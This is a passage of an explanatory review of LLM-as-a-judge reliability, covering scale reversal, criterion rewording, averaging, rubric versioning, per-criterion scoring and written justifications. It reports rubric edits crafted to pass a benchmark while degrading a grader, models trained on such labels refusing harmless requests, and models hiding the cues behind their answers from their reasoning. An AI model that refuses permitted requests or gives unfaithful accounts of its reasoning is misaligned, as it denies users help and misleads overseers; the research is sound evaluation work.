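Reversal affects Gemma-4-31B more than gpt-5.4, although the two look equally reliable after it. Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when nothing is reversed, so nearly all of its disagreement comes from the reversal, while most of gpt-5.4's would have occurred anyway. Gemma ranks second among the seven graders on raw agreement, but sixth after subtracting the disagreement that occurs without reversal.

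Reversing the scale reduced agreement below that of a plain repeat in 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. In 25 of them, the drop was larger than 2 points and statistically clear. On BiGGen Bench, reversal also changed which system two of the seven graders ranked first.

Grader instability explains little of the disagreement between scores on the normal and reversed scales. Repeating the grading on the normal scale alone would not show whether reversing the scale makes a grader less stable, so Kim and colleagues tested the consistency of gpt-4o-mini on both scales, using part of SummEval. The model agreed with itself 90% of the time on the normal scale and 87% on the reversed one, but only 65% of the time across the two.

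The kind of criterion also seems to matter. For six of the seven graders, SummEval's consistency criterion (whether the source article supports the summary) was the least affected, while coherence and relevance moved more. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a criterion is steadier when the grader can check it against something outside its own impression. Safety was among the qualities most affected, even though their rubrics for it were fairly explicit.

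Li, Dou and colleagues give no baseline for how often a grader changes its scores when the same prompt is repeated. In the reversal study, gpt-4o-mini changed about 6% of its BiGGen Bench scores on a repeat. GPT-4o changed 24% of its scores on that benchmark when Li, Dou and colleagues listed the levels from 5 to 1. If GPT-4o is about as stable as gpt-4o-mini, the order caused most of those changes. For a less stable grader, noise could account for a much larger share.

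### Rewording a criterion

Rewording is harder to test because two sentences rarely mean exactly the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each grading prompt, which people then checked. In one rewording, the criterion "understandable" became "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models graded outputs from 12 datasets with each version of the prompts.

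Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and can compare more than two sets of scores. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with an identical prompt. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their main results, though elsewhere they give an overall figure of 0.24. Agreement was highest, at 0.69, for judging whether evidence supported an answer, and was 0.28 for overall ratings of open-ended answers. Ten human annotators who worked from the same set of wordings reached 0.80.

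The wordings may not have been fully equivalent. Other annotators rated how similar the tasks in each pair of prompts were, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. "Easy to comprehend" is arguably a stricter demand than "understandable", and some rewordings also changed the grader's assigned role or answer format. But the human annotators faced the same differences and remained much more consistent, so a change in meaning probably doesn't fully explain the result.

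The best wording is hard to choose in advance. How similar two prompts were in meaning, as measured by a language model, did not predict how well their scores would agree. On three datasets, the original prompt ranked third or fourth of the five by correlation with human scores, but the best wording's correlation was at most 0.02 higher. As with the order of levels, rewording changed many individual scores but barely changed average agreement with people.

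A rubric's tone can push scores in a predictable direction. Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, rewrote a history essay rubric in two ways, one emphasising what a student had achieved and the other what was missing. On a scale from 0 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o together averaged 0.2 points above human scorers with the positive version and 1.2 below them with the negative one. With the neutral original, about 74% of the models' scores matched the human scores exactly, more than with either rewrite. The study used only ten essays, so the size of these shifts is uncertain. With the negative version, Gemini lowered scores for middling essays far more often than GPT-4o did.

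A grader can also give the same verdict when a criterion's meaning changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a test in which a model rewrote HealthBench criteria to mean the opposite, while the conversation and the answer stayed the same. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, should have reversed its verdict each time, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another. When the criterion stayed the same and an answer meant to violate it replaced one meant to satisfy it, the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

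Some of these failures may come from the test materials, because a small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers. An answer can also sometimes fail both a criterion and its supposed opposite. Qwen2.5-7B is a weak grader by current standards, too. Still, the result is a warning against relying on stability alone, because a grader that keeps its score after a rewording may be following the meaning closely or barely using the criterion at all. A useful check of a grader therefore includes some changes to the criterion that should alter the score.

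### Edits that pass a benchmark and fail elsewhere

Teams often check a revised rubric by measuring whether the grader still agrees with human judgments on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (also titled *When Rubrics Backfire*) that this check can miss a serious change. They measured agreement on two sets of paired answers, a benchmark for approving the rubric and a target set that represents the work the grader will do.

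In the worst case, Qwen3-14B had to choose the more harmless of two answers. With the edited rubric, its agreement with people rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target set, only slightly better than guessing.

This can happen because a benchmark tests only some of the choices a rubric is used to make. Suppose the clinic adds the sentence "A safe answer avoids details that a patient could misuse." On questions about dangerous overdoses, the new sentence and the old rubric favour the same answers. On an ordinary question about two medicines, the new sentence may favour an answer that leaves out the maximum dose. If the benchmark contains only overdose questions, the edit looks harmless or even helpful. One of the edited rubrics in the study had a similar fault, since it treated refusing to engage as the safest response, even to innocent requests.

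Reading the rubric might not have exposed the problem. In blind comparisons, both people and language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals.

The 27.9-point loss came from edits that Ding and colleagues selected to lower accuracy on the target set while preserving benchmark performance, so it does not predict the effect of ordinary editing. When they edited rubrics only to improve benchmark performance, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by 2.4 points on the same target set and fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points on the other three. These accidental losses are much smaller but still large enough to reverse a close comparison.

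Rubric edits that distort a grader's choices can also harm models trained on those choices. The training teaches a model to produce answers like the one the grader preferred in each pair and to avoid answers like the other. Ding and colleagues trained one copy of a model on choices made under the original rubric and another on choices made under the edited one, then had DeepSeek-V3 compare their answers. When both training and testing used the target set, the copy trained with the edited rubric won 40.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness. In their examples, models trained with the edited rubric gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have helped, and refused harmless requests.

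Although the grader did well on the benchmark, the second copy of the model, trained on labels from both sets, won only 23.9% of the harmlessness comparisons even on benchmark questions. A grader can agree with people equally often under two rubrics and still make different choices, and the new model learns from those choices.

### Averaging over versions

If one order of a rubric's levels favours some levels over others, averaging scores over several orders should cancel part of the error. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders with ten repeats of the usual order. Averaging over the balanced orders detectably improved the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of grader and dataset, by up to 0.083, and never detectably reduced it. The gains were mostly for graders that strongly favoured certain positions. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones, so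 evaluators can shuffle the levels at random.

Averaging scores over three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement from all ten, and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random orders, but they took one score from a shuffled list instead of averaging several. Even then, shuffling did not always do harm, as GPT-4o's rank correlation with people on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.567 to 0.595.

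Telling the grader to ignore the order had almost no effect on its preference, and asking it to reason step by step reduced the preference by only 8%. Writing the levels as a paragraph made the preference 21% stronger. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it the most, by about a third.

Averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales is less convincing as a remedy. On the two benchmarks with graded human scores, it improved agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases. But an average of two scores may be better than a single score whatever the scale, so Kim and colleagues also compared the mixed average with averages of two normal scores and of two reversed scores. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 combinations of grader and benchmark. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on RewardBench was 2.8 points higher with the mixed average than with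 two normal scores, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed scores, so most of that gain seems to come from the reversed scale itself.

Averaging over several wordings makes scores more stable but requires one call for each wording. Subasic and colleagues report that a selective version provided 86% of the stability gained by using all five wordings, with about twice as many calls as a single wording instead of five times as many. But if every wording favours long answers, the average will too. Combining different graders has a similar limit. In the study by Ding and colleagues, a majority vote of three graders recovered at most 3.7 percentage points of the lost accuracy and reduced the 27.9-point loss only to 25.7 points.

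### Freezing the rubric and testing edits

Once the clinic has finished its trials, it should freeze the rubric before anyone sees the results of the main comparison. Otherwise it could keep adjusting seemingly harmless wording until the expected system wins, perhaps without noticing. It has to freeze everything the grader receives, including the order of levels and criteria, the labels, the examples, any reference answer and the surrounding instructions. It should also fix the grader's model version and settings.

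Freezing a rubric makes the conditions equal for both systems, but it doesn't correct a rubric that already favours one of them. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes RULERS, a system that goes further by translating the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusting the distribution of the scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the system's results stayed relatively stable when the researchers reversed the order of the criteria or reworded the rubric. The adjustment may partly explain this stability, since another method that adjusted its scores afterwards was also steadier than those that did not.

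A rubric sometimes has to change, for instance when new medical guidance makes a criterion obsolete. Each edit should create a new numbered version, and the clinic should store the version number with every score. Otherwise it may compare System A's scores from version 1 with System B's from version 2 and mistake the effect of the edit for a difference in quality.

Before adopting an edit, the clinic can test it on a fixed set of outputs:

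1. Choose outputs that cover the range of quality and the kinds of question that patients really ask. Include some deliberately bad answers, and keep the whole set out of the final comparison.
2. Have a doctor score the set without seeing the grader's scores.
3. Score the set twice with the old version. The differences between these two runs show how much the grader varies on its own.
4. Make one edit, give the rubric a new version number, and score the same outputs twice more with the same grader and settings.
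5. Compare the versions output by output and system by system, then check both against the doctor's scores.

Suppose the clinic reuses the 12 answers from its trial. The top clarity level reads "a patient could follow the advice without asking anyone", and someone tidies the wording to "the advice is short and plain enough for a patient to follow".

| Invented example | Doctor | Old, run 1 | Old, run 2 | New, run 1 | New, run 2 |
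|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| A3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Bad 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **System A average** | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
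| **System B average** | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Five of the 12 scores changed between the first run with the old wording and the first run with the new one, compared with one when the grader repeated the old version. System A led by 0.6 points with the old wording, but System B leads by 0.4 with the new one. The likely cause is the word "short", if System B's answers are briefer. The average over all 12 answers fell slightly, from 3.50 to 3.42, so someone who checked only that average would approve the edit.

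The clinic can use the doctor's scores to decide which version to keep. The first run with the old wording matches the doctor on 11 of the 12 answers, and the first run with the new wording matches on 8, so the clinic should reject this edit, or remove "short" and test again. Without the doctor's scores, the clinic would know only that the wording matters, since Han and Kim found that a clearer rubric can make graders agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

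Twelve answers are enough to catch a shift this large, but not a rare one. If an edit affects one output in 20, a set of 12 will include no affected outputs more than half the time, while a set of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. Ding and colleagues' results show why the set also needs new cases when patients start asking new kinds of question. Requiring good performance on a second benchmark cut one loss in helpfulness accuracy from 9.5 to 4.3 points, but left the 27.9-point loss unchanged. If the clinic adopts an edit, it should rescore both systems' answers to all 40 questions with the new version before comparing them.

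## Scoring one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

Once the clinic has frozen its rubric, it can start scoring. A human scorer gets the patient's question, one answer, the rubric and a form with a line for each criterion. The scorer reads the answer, looks for what the first criterion describes, notes what is there, enters a verdict and moves to the next line. A model grader gets the same material as a prompt and returns the completed form in a fixed layout so a program can read the verdicts.

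*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a typical form for a model grader. The grader receives a conversation and a numbered list of criteria, and for each criterion it writes an explanation and a verdict of true or false. The instructions settle some cases that scorers might otherwise treat differently. A criterion with several requirements is true only if the answer meets all of them, but an answer doesn't need to include every example that follows "such as". For a criterion that describes a fault, "true" means that the fault is present.

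A completed form for one of the clinic's answers might look like this:

| Criterion (invented example) | Explanation | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the interaction (+5) | Says that the first medicine strengthens the second | True | +5 |
| States the maximum dose (+3) | Gives no dose | False | 0 |
| Says when to seek care (+2) | Tells the patient to call a doctor about dizziness | True | +2 |
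| Invents a fact (−4) | Claims a "two-hour rule" that no source supports | True | −4 |

A program then applies the clinic's weighting formula, which gives 0.30. The clinic can average these scores over its 40 questions. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, instead pools the yes/no verdicts from all its questions and reports the percentage that are "yes". Pooling gives more weight to questions with more criteria. If a system meets five of ten criteria on one question and two of two on another, pooling gives it 58% and averaging gives it 75%.

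The clinic still has to decide how many criteria the grader should score per call. In single-criterion scoring, each call contains one criterion, so each answer takes four calls. In whole-rubric scoring, one call contains all four criteria and returns four verdicts.

### G-Eval and the probability-weighted score

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential version of this form-filling method. Its prompt for scoring news summaries described the task and defined one quality, such as coherence, to be scored from 1 to 5. The model first turned this description into a list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary covers them. It then received the description, the steps, the article and a summary, followed by a form with the quality's name and a blank for the score.

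The scores had two problems. On some tasks the grader gave nearly everything the same number, often a 3, and it usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Many summaries therefore tied. Liu and colleagues' solution was the probability-weighted average mentioned earlier:

score = sum of (probability of each score × that score)

If the grader assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 3, 4 and 5 for one summary, the weighted score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. Another summary with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 gets 3.7, although 4 is the most likely score for both.

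GPT-4 did not output these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times and used the share of each answer as its probability. This adds some noise. With the probabilities in the first example, the average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.16 points.

The weighting helped the weaker model more. On the SummEval summaries, it raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514. GPT-4's Kendall's tau fell slightly with the weighting, from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ties inflating the unweighted figure.

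Researchers still use the method. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 100, and *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimates the probabilities from 20 runs, as Liu and colleagues did. The weighted score reflects how the grader divides its probability among scores but doesn't remove biases such as severity.

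### The halo effect

The oldest argument for judging criteria separately comes from research on human raters. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied officers' ratings of their soldiers and found that ratings of different qualities were more strongly correlated than he thought plausible. For one group of raters, physique correlated at 0.31 with intelligence and 0.39 with leadership. Thorndike concluded that the officers' general impression of each man had influenced every rating, and he named this the halo effect.

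Scores on different criteria can correlate without a halo effect, because a student who organises an essay well may also write good sentences. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the correlation that real quality and grader severity could explain, then measured what remained between the scores for the five ENEM competencies. When the 12 model graders scored all five in one call, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26. When six of the cheaper graders scored each competency in a separate call, their median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six.

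This is good evidence that separate calls make scores more independent, but independent scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Sunkavalli also ran this test after the main study, so it was exploratory.

It is unresolved whether model graders have a stronger halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but it used Brazilian essays for the graders and English essays for the people. On the same two sets of English essays, the graders' median halo estimates were 0.19 and 0.37, while the trained raters' estimates were higher, at 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. But the human estimates depend heavily on the method. When Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to the human scores alone, the same raters' estimates were between 0.00 and 0.26.

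### Rubric interference

A halo effect pulls the scores for different criteria in the same direction, but criteria can also affect one another in less regular ways. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, which defines rubric interference as a change in the verdict on one criterion depending on which other criteria are in the same call.

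The researchers tested four open-weight graders on medical conversations from HealthBench, scientific answers from ResearchQA and general instructions from the FLASK benchmark. They kept the output and the criterion the same and changed the rest of the list in four ways: expanding it from one criterion to the full list, lengthening a short list, reordering the criteria, and adding unrelated criteria to a relevant list.

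On HealthBench, the largest grader, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it scored them one at a time or all at once, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower because one changed verdict is enough to create a mismatch, so a modest number of changes can affect many conversations. If changes were independent, about 30% of conversations with ten criteria would have none. Random variation is unlikely to explain most of the changes, since every grader gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time on repeated runs.

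Interference grew with the number of criteria scored together. When Qwen3-32B scored two criteria at once on ResearchQA, where scores run from 0 to 4, its scores differed by 0.20 points on average from those it gave when scoring each criterion separately. With eight criteria, the average difference was 0.36 points.

A total can hide these changes. In one FLASK example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when it judged them separately. When it judged them together, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, so a team that used only totals would have missed the change, even though it would have altered a diagnosis of what was wrong with the answer.

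Yu and colleagues' method, SARA, trains a grader to reason about each criterion in a list as if it were scoring that criterion alone. The grader is given the whole list, while a slowly updated copy of it is given one criterion at a time, and training pulls the grader's analysis of each criterion toward the copy's. For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, the share of answers on which every score matched the one given separately rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-32B showed no improvement on HealthBench, and gains were much smaller when Qwen3-14B reasoned in a hidden block of text before answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on verdicts from scoring each criterion separately made Qwen3-14B about as consistent on ResearchQA as SARA did, but changed the grader's original judgments more.

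This remedy's weakness is that it treats the separate verdict as the correct one. Yu and colleagues compared the graders with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, and the two smallest agreed with it more when they judged the criteria together. Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 was 77.3% when it judged the whole list at once and 72.9% when it judged each criterion separately. After training, its agreement when judging the whole list fell to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 is another model, so these results don't show that the joint verdicts were right, but a grader can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

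### More lenient verdicts in a longer list

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) found a more predictable effect in much longer lists. The Princeton researchers simplified OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, into 57 short rules. Six graders, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 500 exchanges between a user and an AI model, both with a separate call for each rule and with a single call that required a verdict on all 57. The researchers repeated each call five times.

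Depending on the grader, 65% to 79% of the rules had a clearly different violation rate when the grader saw one rule at a time than when it saw the full list. In almost all of these cases, the grader was more lenient with the full list. Liao and colleagues describe an exchange in which a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI model recommended trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation of any rule when it saw the full list.

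Many of the largest shifts affected rules of style, such as "Be concise and conversational". The more lenient verdict may be better for these rules, since a grader who knows that an answer must also be thorough has a reason to excuse its length. But graders also became more lenient on rules that OpenAI gives its highest priority, including one about preventing imminent harm.

Liao and colleagues use the term multi-rule inconsistency for exchanges where the grader's verdict on the whole list of rules differs from the one implied by its separate verdicts on each rule. An exchange fails overall if it violates any one rule. The inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

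Part of that rise comes from false positives accumulating across separate checks. Suppose a grader wrongly reports a violation in 2% of these checks, independently for each rule. Over 57 rules, it will report at least one false violation in 68% of exchanges that break no rule. A high inconsistency rate therefore doesn't show that the verdict on the full list is wrong. The comparison of individual rules avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence that the surrounding list makes graders lenient.

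The most obvious remedy, a form that requires a verdict on every rule, was unreliable. Compared with a plain question about the whole list, it reduced inconsistency for three graders but increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The graders already combined the verdicts they gave in one call almost perfectly, so the inconsistency came from the individual verdicts, which a better form doesn't necessarily change.

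Training the grader worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole list of rules matched its separate verdicts on each rule, and inconsistency on new exchanges fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They also tried leaving the grader unchanged and having a program rewrite the rules, with one model role revising unclear rules and another searching for cases that were still ambiguous. The two best rewrites made 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges newly consistent, but made 4.0% newly inconsistent. Both rewrites added explicit priorities and exemptions, which can change what the rules require, so a person should check them.

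Stating priorities is not enough by itself to make graders consistent. When Liao and colleagues restored the Model Spec's original five levels of priority, inconsistency fell for three graders, rose for two and did not clearly change for one.

Leniency can change which system wins even when it affects both systems equally. In the fictional clinic's penalty example, System B wins 0.72 to 0.70 because System A invents more facts. If scoring the whole rubric at once makes the grader overlook half of each system's invented facts, System A wins with an average of 0.75 to System B's 0.73.

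### When to judge criteria together

Cost is the main argument for whole-rubric scoring. Prosa uses it so that the grader processes each conversation only once. Cost falls by a smaller proportion than the number of calls, because the grader writes an explanation for every criterion in either mode. Suppose that, for each of the clinic's answers, the question, answer and instructions take 1,100 tokens, each criterion takes 50 and each explanation takes 60. The grader reads 4,600 tokens over four separate calls and 1,300 in one joint call, but writes 240 either way. If a written token costs five times as much as a read token, the four separate calls cost about 2.3 times as much as the joint call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) likewise reports that separate calls raise costs far less than they raise the number of requests.

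A better argument for scoring the whole rubric at once is that some criteria depend on one another. If the right advice is never to combine the two medicines, "States the maximum dose" may not apply, but a grader given only this criterion will mark the answer down. Separate calls can also punish one mistake twice. A false statement about the interaction fails the first criterion, and another call may count it as an invented fact. Judges in court face a similar problem and, as Liao and colleagues note, traditionally read a law as a whole.

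Scoring the whole rubric at once gives the grader the context to resolve such conflicts, but without specifying how. The clinic would do better to write the connection into the criterion, for example "States the maximum dose, or correctly says not to combine the medicines", so that each call contains what the grader needs. If the connections are too complicated to write down, the clinic can score the related criteria together in a small group and the rest separately.

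The evidence on accuracy mostly favours separate calls, though the size of the advantage depends on the task. In Huynh and colleagues' instruction-following test, GPT-4o agreed with people much less when it gave all its yes/no verdicts in one call. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares the two modes on part of a benchmark called RuVerBench, with six models as graders. For research reports, putting several criteria in one call made little difference to accuracy, which rose in some cases and fell in others. For the work of coding agents, it reduced accuracy much more. Separate calls therefore matter more for coding agents, but these agents can produce long transcripts, which are the most expensive to process repeatedly.

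Separate calls are also easier to maintain. If the clinic adds a fifth criterion to a joint form, the other four verdicts may change, so it has to score everything again. With separate calls, it needs to score only the new criterion.

For the clinic, with four criteria and short answers, single-criterion scoring is the sensible choice. It matters most for the criteria on the interaction and invented facts, which carry the most points. Whole-rubric scoring is reasonable for a first look at many drafts, or for a large benchmark where a trial has shown that the two modes give nearly the same verdicts. Human scorers can also limit the halo effect by judging every answer on one criterion before starting the next, but they have to read each answer four times.

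The clinic can run this trial on the 12 answers its doctor has already scored, provided the doctor also gives a verdict on each of the four criteria, for a total of 48 verdicts. The grader should produce its own 48 verdicts twice in each mode, as in the test of a rubric edit. If the modes differ mainly on "Invents a fact", the doctor's verdicts will show whether the grader is missing inventions when it scores the criteria together or reporting ones that aren't there when it scores them separately.

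## Written justifications and their effect on the score

The clinic can see from a score of 0.30 that an answer did badly, but not why. The scorer's notes can supply the reason. A reviewer can compare a note with the answer to catch a wrong score, and anyone revising the rubric can look for criteria on which scorers give conflicting reasons. When two scorers disagree, their notes can show whether one missed something or both saw the same thing and judged it differently.

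Notes can also change the scores they are supposed to explain, because reasons written before the score can influence it. A scorer who writes the reasons afterwards may use them to defend a verdict already reached. A reviewer may later read the note instead of the answer and accept the scorer's conclusion.

### A disagreement that only comments could explain

The Thai bar examination is a good example of what comments can reveal. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) had three trained examiners score the same 15 essay answers out of 10. Each examiner had the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation, and none saw the others' scores.

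In one question, an electrical goods company replaces its directors and registers the change. Before the official gazette publishes the change, two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The seller can claim the price from the company because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a third party who acts in good faith. One candidate reached the right conclusion and gave the substance of the good-faith argument, but never named the section. The first examiner scored the answer 1, the second 7 and the third 8.

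For a correct final answer, the regulation ties the score to the quality of the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

The first examiner thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable. The second thought the candidate had applied the rule without naming it, and the third found the omission acceptable. All three agreed on what the candidate had written and that the conclusion was right, but they disagreed about how heavily to penalize a missing citation, which the regulation doesn't specify.

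The scores alone could not have shown this, because a 1 can also go to a wrong final answer with somewhat acceptable reasoning, and a reader could think the first examiner had rejected the conclusion. On the three answers that omitted the citation, the first examiner averaged 1.3, while the other two averaged 6.7 and 7.2. On the 12 answers without this omission, the first examiner averaged 5.5, close to the other two at 6.3 and 6.1. The first examiner therefore does not seem to be harsh in general, and a severity correction of the kind described earlier would miss most of the problem. The Bar Council would do better to decide how many points to deduct for the omission and add that to the regulation.

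Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the same materials to 26 models, and 22 of them scored the three disputed answers in or near the range used by the two more generous examiners. None consistently matched the strict examiner. An evaluator who relied on these models would have seen much less disagreement and might not have noticed that the regulation was incomplete. But the three models that the researchers studied most closely mentioned Section 1023/1 in every justification for the disputed answers. Even when scores agree, an evaluator can look for an omission that graders repeatedly mention in their justifications.

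Notes can also reveal that a score doesn't follow from them. GPT-5.4 Mini repeatedly wrote that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then put the answer in the category for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses but gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, a pattern that someone reading only its notes would have had no reason to suspect.

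The study covered only 15 answers and three examiners, too few to show how common such gaps are. Only one examiner took the strict view, so it may be a personal habit rather than a view shared by a minority of examiners. The comments would still have shown the Bar Council which rule was missing.

### The order of reasons and score

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the prompt asks for reasons before the score, the score depends partly on those reasons, whether they are sound or not. Reasons written after the score cannot affect it. In the Thai study, the models returned a category, then a score, then a justification, so their justifications could only explain scores they had already given.

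Putting the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they determine the score. A person can decide that an answer is bad after reading two sentences and then fill in the reasons, and a model can favour a verdict before it writes any. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models used hidden cues to reach their answers but left those cues out of their step-by-step reasoning. A justification is faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict. A reader can't judge faithfulness from the text alone, because an unfaithful justification may be just as convincing.

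Researchers can change something that should not matter and see whether the verdict or the explanation changes, as Tapwal and colleagues did.

### Irrelevant labels on equal summaries

In the experiment, a grader read a document and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary or declared a tie. Most of the tests used two summaries with the same content, both written by the same language model, so a preference for either could not reflect much difference in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs. One called 94 of them ties, and the other called 92 ties.

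Five small open models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B) judged 1,000 pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **True:** one label identified a summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional program, which builds summaries from sentences in the source.
- **Flipped:** the two labels changed places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries had labels that looked credible but carried no useful information.
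- **Reveal-after:** the grader judged the pair with flipped labels, then saw the true labels and judged again.

(The name "true" is misleading for the equal pairs, because a language model wrote both summaries.)

The graders worked under three protocols. In the plain protocol, they gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the criterion-guided protocol, they were also told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, each grader first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the document or the summaries, without giving a verdict. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it could no longer change. The combined scores decided the verdict.

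In the reveal-after condition, graders revised most of their verdicts under the first two protocols but far fewer when the evidence was locked:

| Grader | Plain | Criterion-guided | Evidence locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Tapwal and colleagues interpret the high figures as evidence that graders follow labels, but their other counts make this doubtful. The next table shows how many times out of 1,000 each grader preferred the first summary under the plain protocol.

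| Grader | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, which were close to an even split without them. Mistral and Zephyr then chose the first summary every time, even when the labels were swapped. If they had been following the labels, the swap should have moved their preference to the second summary.

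This makes the revision rates harder to interpret. Mistral reached the same verdicts whether it was given true or flipped labels from the start, yet it revised 76% of its verdicts when it was given one set after the other. A tendency to change its verdict when given new information and asked again could explain that, whatever the labels contain. None of the five conditions asked the grader to judge again with the same labels, so the experiment can't separate this tendency from an effect of the labels' content.

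Frequent ties are a simpler explanation for the low revision rates with locked evidence than better use of evidence. Graders using this protocol declared a tie in 82–94% of blind comparisons, and almost as often with labels, so they had few preferences to revise. These ties were usually right, since the human checkers also declared ties. But a grader that declared a tie every time, without reading anything, would have had a perfect record on these pairs. To show that locking evidence improves judgment, a study would also have to find that graders using the protocol pick the better summary when there is one.

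The ties could have come from the required quotations, the rule against the grader editing its notes, or the use of combined scores to decide the verdict. Two nearly identical summaries will often get the same scores on four criteria, and equal totals produce a tie even if the quotations have no effect. Testing each part of the protocol separately would show which one matters.

### Explanations that changed while the verdict did not

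Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the labels left the verdict unchanged. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, known as an embedding, and measured the distance between two explanations:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The distance is 0 for identical embeddings and 1 for opposite ones. It averaged about 0.75 to 0.81 for every grader, which the researchers describe as substantial rewriting. That is surprisingly high, because embeddings with no similarity would be 0.5 apart, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should normally be closer than that. The finding deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

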